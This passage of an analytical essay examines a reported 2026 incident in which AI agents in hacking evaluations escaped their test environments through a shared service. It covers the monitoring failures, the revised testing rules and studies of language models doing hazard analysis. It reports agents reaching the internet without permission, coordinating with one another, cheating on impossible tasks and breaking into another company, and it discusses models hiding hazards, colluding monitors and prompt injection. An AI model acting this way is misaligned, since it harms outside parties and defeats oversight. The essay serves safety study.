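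METR's findings have some limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR says the report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response, so the public account of the warning signs comes mostly from OpenAI.

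### A failure to act or a failure to look

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The dates in OpenAI's report support this:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that it did not need to stop.
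- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.

The first sign came 46 days before the break-in began. By then, METR had published its warning about rogue deployments. A better list of risks would not obviously have changed the decision on 27 June, because the people who decided already had evidence of the problem.

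The other explanation is that developers overlooked the risks of testing itself. Frameworks built on capability thresholds use tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so analysts can easily forget that a test might be dangerous too. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model needs safeguards during development only once it reaches the Critical threshold. But the company has to test the model to learn whether it has reached that threshold, and it turns off some safeguards to do so. The greatest danger may therefore come during testing, before the result that would require more safeguards.

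The companies' monitoring had a similar gap. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that an automated monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But OpenAI now says this kind of monitoring had focused on coding rather than research work, which includes tests. It estimates its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

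Replacing capability thresholds with a systems-based method would not necessarily have solved this. Carlucci and colleagues drew the system's boundary around the developer. All six losses they listed fall on the developer, such as lost revenue or lost control of its own software, so a break-in at another company would count only if it affected the developer. They acknowledged that this choice "appears to understate the stakes". Their hazards still apply well to the incident, including agents that work faster than people can detect and stop them, and safeguards that do not match a model's real abilities. They had also found nobody named in public documents as having the power to pause a model at short notice.

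The control structure for the example system has the same gap. It includes the managers, engineers, staff and customers, but not the people who turn off the filters to test a new version. An analyst could add this row:

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Stop a test | Model without filters | Test score |

The feedback column shows that the testers learn how well the model performed but not what it did, so a model that cheated by breaking into another company's computers would seem more capable. An analyst who then asked when the testers might stop a test too late would come to consider the kind of decision that OpenAI's staff faced in June.

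The failure to look explains more of Anthropic's case, because the company found the breaches only by searching old records. Two of the three organisations had not noticed them either. At OpenAI, the failure to act seems more important after May, but the two explanations overlap. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders could repair a compromised service without asking why the agents were cooperating, and they would have had more reason to ask if the company's threat model had included cooperation between agents under test.

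### Hindsight and small numbers

Predictions are much easier to find once we know what to look for. Almost any AI incident would probably resemble at least one entry in the MIT repository, and nobody could have acted on all of Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios at once. To judge these documents fairly, we have to consider their precision as well as their recall, and so count the many warnings that have not come true.

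The warning signs also stood out less at the time. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months. Those alerts came from a different monitoring system, but they give some idea of how much suspicious behaviour staff were already handling. It would be unfair to treat every unexplored alert as negligence. The handling of the 27 June alert is harder to excuse, because responders had investigated it and knew that agents were misusing a shared service.

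The incidents are not enough to estimate how often tests go wrong. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. But most of those runs may have had no open internet connection. If, for example, only 1,200 had one, the rate among runs where a breach was possible would be one in 200. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the six were not independent.

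If incidents are counted instead of runs, there are only three. Even if they were independent and Anthropic had found every one, the 95% confidence interval for the true average number of incidents over the same number of runs would be about 0.6 to 8.8. The 700 agents at OpenAI can't be counted as separate events, because they recruited and helped one another, and one successful defence on 8 July might have prevented all of them from attacking.

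The incidents are better evidence about individual assumptions. For example, a single break-in is enough to disprove the assumption that a model without direct internet access cannot reach the internet.

### New rules for testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their rules to address the assumptions that failed:

| Assumption | What happened | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking direct internet access is enough | Agents went through a shared service | OpenAI requires several independent barriers and blocks indirect routes for high-risk work |
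| Agents in separate tests work alone | About 1,200 exchanged messages | OpenAI is making unauthorised cooperation a reason to escalate an incident |
| Tasks have a legitimate solution | Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat | Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable |
| An outside tester's environment is sealed | A tester left internet access open | Anthropic asks testers to verify the settings before every evaluation |

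Anthropic also wants testers to have a model try to escape from the environment under close supervision before the real test. This is in effect a way to identify hazards, since the model might find an escape route that no analyst anticipated. The instructions should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if a configuration mistake gives the model access, but the second becomes false, and the model may then treat other things it was told as doubtful.

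OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test that responders investigated on 27 June, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return to use, which would address part of the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found.

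A thirty-minute limit would probably have been short enough in July, because about eleven and a half hours passed between the agents' first access to confidential data at Hugging Face and their first commands on its servers. A faster group of agents could make that limit too long, so OpenAI would need to reconsider it as its models improve. The safety cases OpenAI has since introduced could help if they state how quickly a model can do damage, because a later test could then show that a safety case no longer holds.

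Anthropic also tested whether training tasks that allow cheating could be one cause. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and British incidents. The model tried to break out and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not behave as badly. But Claude models without this training had broken into real systems, so good behaviour in a simulation is limited reassurance. The experiment suggests that developers should look for hazards in the training tasks as well as in the finished model. In April, before anyone knew of the breaches, Anthropic had frozen changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

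The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A shared log would help analysts see which assumptions fail repeatedly. It could also include near misses, such as a model that finds an open connection and reports it, to show when the safeguards work.

Tests that need internet access remain difficult because the developer cannot seal the environment. Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. They could start by planting forbidden actions in the records and counting how many the monitor misses, but they would also need to test the monitor against a model told to evade it.

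## Whether AI systems can do the analysis

Language models could do much more in hazard analysis than look for escape routes before a test. Mylius argues that a systematic method such as STPA lets developers hand more of the analysis to language models, leaving less for scarce experts to do. STPA divides the work into small questions, so a person can check each answer. A model could work through those questions for every control action in a large company and repeat the analysis whenever engineers changed the filters. It would also get through a long catalogue without fatigue, whereas students who applied STRIDE missed about two-thirds of the threats even with a handbook open.

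Sceptics expect models to repeat hazards that are common in their training data and to add plausible but false ones. They also worry that a model will have the same blind spots as the AI systems it analyses. A developer could then receive a long, well-organised list that omits the hazards most important to identify.

### What the model drafts and what people check

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides STPA between a language model and ordinary software. An engineer writes a short description of the system, and the model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The software then creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each form an unsafe action can take. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why that form does not apply. It then writes a safety constraint for each unsafe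 action.

Eight automatic checks then flag vague words such as "adequate", safety standards not on a reference list, and findings with no stated level of confidence. If any check finds an error, the software won't produce a version for distribution unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

An entry can pass all these checks and still describe something that could never happen, so a person has to judge the content. The engineer should also correct the control structure before the model continues, because the software creates no entries for a controller the model left out.

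Models often describe one hazard in several ways, and somebody has to merge the duplicates. Tetteh and colleagues' tool ignores common words such as "the" and "too", and matches two entries if more than 40% of the different words used across them appear in both. "Staff suspend the account too late" and "reviewers close the login after the attack" therefore count as two hazards, because they share none of the remaining words. But "staff suspend the account too late" and "staff suspend the account too early" share three of five words and count as one hazard, although they need opposite remedies. When the researchers used a separate language model to compare meanings instead, the match rate for most kinds of entry rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. Agreement between two models therefore depends heavily on how researchers match the models' findings.

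A model can help with STRIDE in a similar way. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) give their ThreMoLIA tool a data-flow diagram and a description of the system. The tool looks up relevant entries in catalogues such as ATLAS, and a language model drafts the threats. A further language-model step removes threats that appear to be invented.

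### The first tests of ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used a GPT-3 version of ChatGPT to analyse the hazards of a water heater. They asked 78 questions based on STPA, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water hotter than 90°C. They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something wrong in 59%. One wrong answer was that the valve letting water into the tank had no effect on the temperature of the water coming out.

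The answers got worse as the heater became more complicated. The share of words that were correct and useful fell from 49% for the simplest of three versions to 28% for the most complex, while the share that were wrong rose from 11% to 36%. The researchers had also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, because it otherwise raised possibilities such as the water freezing. This simplified the experiment, but it also excluded possibilities that an analyst looking for new hazards might have wanted to consider.

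Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses of two systems, automatic emergency braking in cars and electricity demand management, with published human analyses. When they asked for a whole STPA at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed others that the experts had listed. When they led it through the steps one at a time, it found everything on the experts' lists and more. It did best when experts examined each answer before asking the next question, but that result measures the experts and ChatGPT together. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

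The wording of the questions also affected the results, and more specific instructions improved precision but reduced recall. Across 38 control actions, questions built around STPA's terms raised the share of answers that were correct by about nine percentage points compared with plain questions. But they produced 1.5 fewer correct findings per control action than questions that followed general advice on prompting.

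### GPT-5 and deliberately flawed software

Both of those studies used models that are now badly outdated, but Adamov and colleagues used GPT-5. They tested against 70 known security flaws in two applications that programmers had deliberately made insecure for people to practise on. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described it or the condition that made it possible. ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the flaws, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram, covered 39. The Microsoft tool missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best version covered all ten.

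The comparison overstates the advantage of ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed. ThreMoLIA's best result on the larger application, 58 of 63 flaws, came from combining two runs that also used project documents. With only the diagram, it covered 46, compared with 35 for the Microsoft tool. GPT-5's training data might also have included the applications. The researchers changed the applications' names for this reason, but a model could still recognise a familiar design.

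The more serious problem is that Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms. They rightly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but under this scoring a tool that printed every threat in every catalogue could get 100%. The figure of 65 out of 70 also can't be compared with the students' recall under STRIDE, because the systems and answer keys were different.

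Other studies suggest that false alarms matter. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers a related task, in which analysts decide which threat reports deserve attention. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, had strong recall but low precision. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models suggested plausible threats, including some missing from the answer key, but they were less thorough and reliable than experts.

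People do not always catch the errors. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 41 participants judged whether suggested security threats were real. The 21 with access to a language model accepted more false threats than the others, and all of them took the first advice it gave. Only two of the 21 had hands-on security experience, so specialists might have done better. But a developer that replaces its analysts with a model and a few junior reviewers would be relying on people much like these participants.

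There is less evidence on whether professionals find such tools useful. *Auspex* (2025) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews answers this question. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system. "An attacker may steal credentials" would fail most of these criteria, although it could match an entry in an answer key.

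### Whether repeated runs miss the same things

If a model misses different hazards each time, a developer can run it several times and combine the lists. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tested this on an early step of STPA, which is to identify the parts of a system involved in control. They gave four models system descriptions from 100 patents and asked for these parts in up to four differently worded questions. The third column below shows what recall would have been if each question had missed parts independently of the others.

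| Questions combined | Recall | Recall with independent misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 | 91% | 96% | 22% |
| 4 | 92% | 99% | 17% |

Asking a second question reduced misses about as much as it would have if the misses were independent, but later questions helped less. After four questions, the models had still missed 8% of the parts, compared with the 1.4% expected from independent misses. Some parts were evidently hard to find however the researchers worded the question.

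Precision fell partly because the models gave the same part several names, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". Chen and Fleming found that models usually failed to match two names for the same part when given only the names, and did better when they could consult the document. After a round of checking and merging, precision rose to 74%, but recall fell to 81%. The best recall and the best precision came from different stages, and the researchers consider the final result inadequate for safety-critical work. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are outdated, and newer ones may find more parts on the first attempt.

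Adamov and colleagues' results show the same pattern with GPT-5. On the larger application, one run covered 54 flaws, another covered 52, and together they covered 58, so they had 48 in common. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 54 × 52 ÷ 48, or 58.5. A developer using it would conclude that the two runs had missed at most one flaw, when they had missed five.

Using different models may do little to avoid shared blind spots. Tetteh and colleagues had four models from three companies analyse the same system, then searched the analyses for 21 general principles of good safety analysis, such as considering how parts interact. The models' scores ranged from 9 to 17, and all four together scored 17, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The length of their analyses also differed greatly. GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe control actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248. A developer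 choosing between these models would have gained more by picking the best one than by adding the other three.

This is weak evidence against using several models, because the search could only find principles on the researchers' own list. If GPT-4o had noticed a real hazard that nobody else had thought of, its score would have stayed the same. But the result shows that using several companies' models doesn't guarantee a wider search. Running one model repeatedly guarantees even less. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 128 unsafe control actions in each of three runs, so its results are stable, but its list could still be incomplete.

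### When a model assesses its own kind

Tetteh and colleagues gave the models an STPA tool that the team had built, which contains a language model. They had already used STPA to derive eight principles for governing such tools. These include logging every request to the model, recording which version answered, and treating the system description as untrusted in case somebody has tampered with it. The analyses from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched all eight principles, while those from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together matched three.

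The perfect score is weaker evidence of the models' ability because their instructions contained the eight principles. When the researchers removed them, the two GPT-4o models matched an average of 4.7 over three runs, so models can think of some hazards of AI tools without being told. The score also depended on the length of the tool's description. The number of matches rose from three to eight when the researchers described the same tool in 490 words instead of 227. No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses.

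All eight principles concern the arrangements around the model, which resemble those around other software. It is harder to find out whether a model would recognise weaknesses in its own judgement. Suppose a customer's document contains hidden text that makes the example model ignore a security rule. If the developer asks another copy of the model to look for hazards in that document, the same text might lead it to report none. A different model could also fail, but only if it had the same weakness.

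A model might also leave out hazards on purpose. The plan that Mylius analysed for supervising an AI agent uses two monitors, a less capable model that the developer believes cannot scheme and a second copy of the agent, which might collude with the original. A developer choosing a model to analyse hazards faces a similar trade-off, because the model it has most reason to trust may also find the fewest hazards.

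One way round this is to have people and a trusted model write the first list of hazards, then let the more capable model add to it but never remove anything. The capable model could still bury the real hazards under hundreds of false ones, much as an attacker could bury real flags in the example system's queue, so the developer would need to limit how many hazards it could submit at once.

This arrangement keeps hazards that people have already found from being dropped, but it can't make a dishonest model reveal others. The developer could plant a few known hazards in the description and see whether the model reports them, but a model that recognised the test might report the planted hazards and still conceal others.

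### Answer keys and blind comparison

Better experiments would do more to settle the dispute than newer models alone. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are outdated, and even Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in these studies, now has successors. Newer models may well make fewer factual mistakes than ChatGPT did about the water heater, but they could still miss the same things as one another, or as the people who check their work.

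Engineers could build a copy of the example system with 20 hidden hazards, including a login that stays valid after a suspension and a rota with nobody on duty at weekends. People should write the answer key, and the developer should keep it private so that no model can see it in training. Analysts alone, a model alone, and analysts with a model could then each get the same system description and number of hours. Somebody would rewrite every finding in a common format so that judges couldn't tell from the style which ones a model had written. The judges would also assess hazards outside the key, so that a new discovery did not count as a mistake.

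Analysts in the group that used a model should write their own list before they see the model's, as reviewers of any analysis should. An analyst who starts with 248 neatly written unsafe control actions may spend the day correcting them and never ask about the rota.

A developer could also test whether a model would have foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face, using a model whose training ended before July 2026. This test is no longer practical with human experts, because most AI safety specialists have now read about the break-in. The developer could give the model documents written before the incident and ask what might go wrong in a test of hacking skill. The useful answers would be that agents could reach the internet through a shared service or leave messages for one another. The developer should also count the other hazards the model lists, because one correct warning among 250 might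 not have changed anyone's decision.
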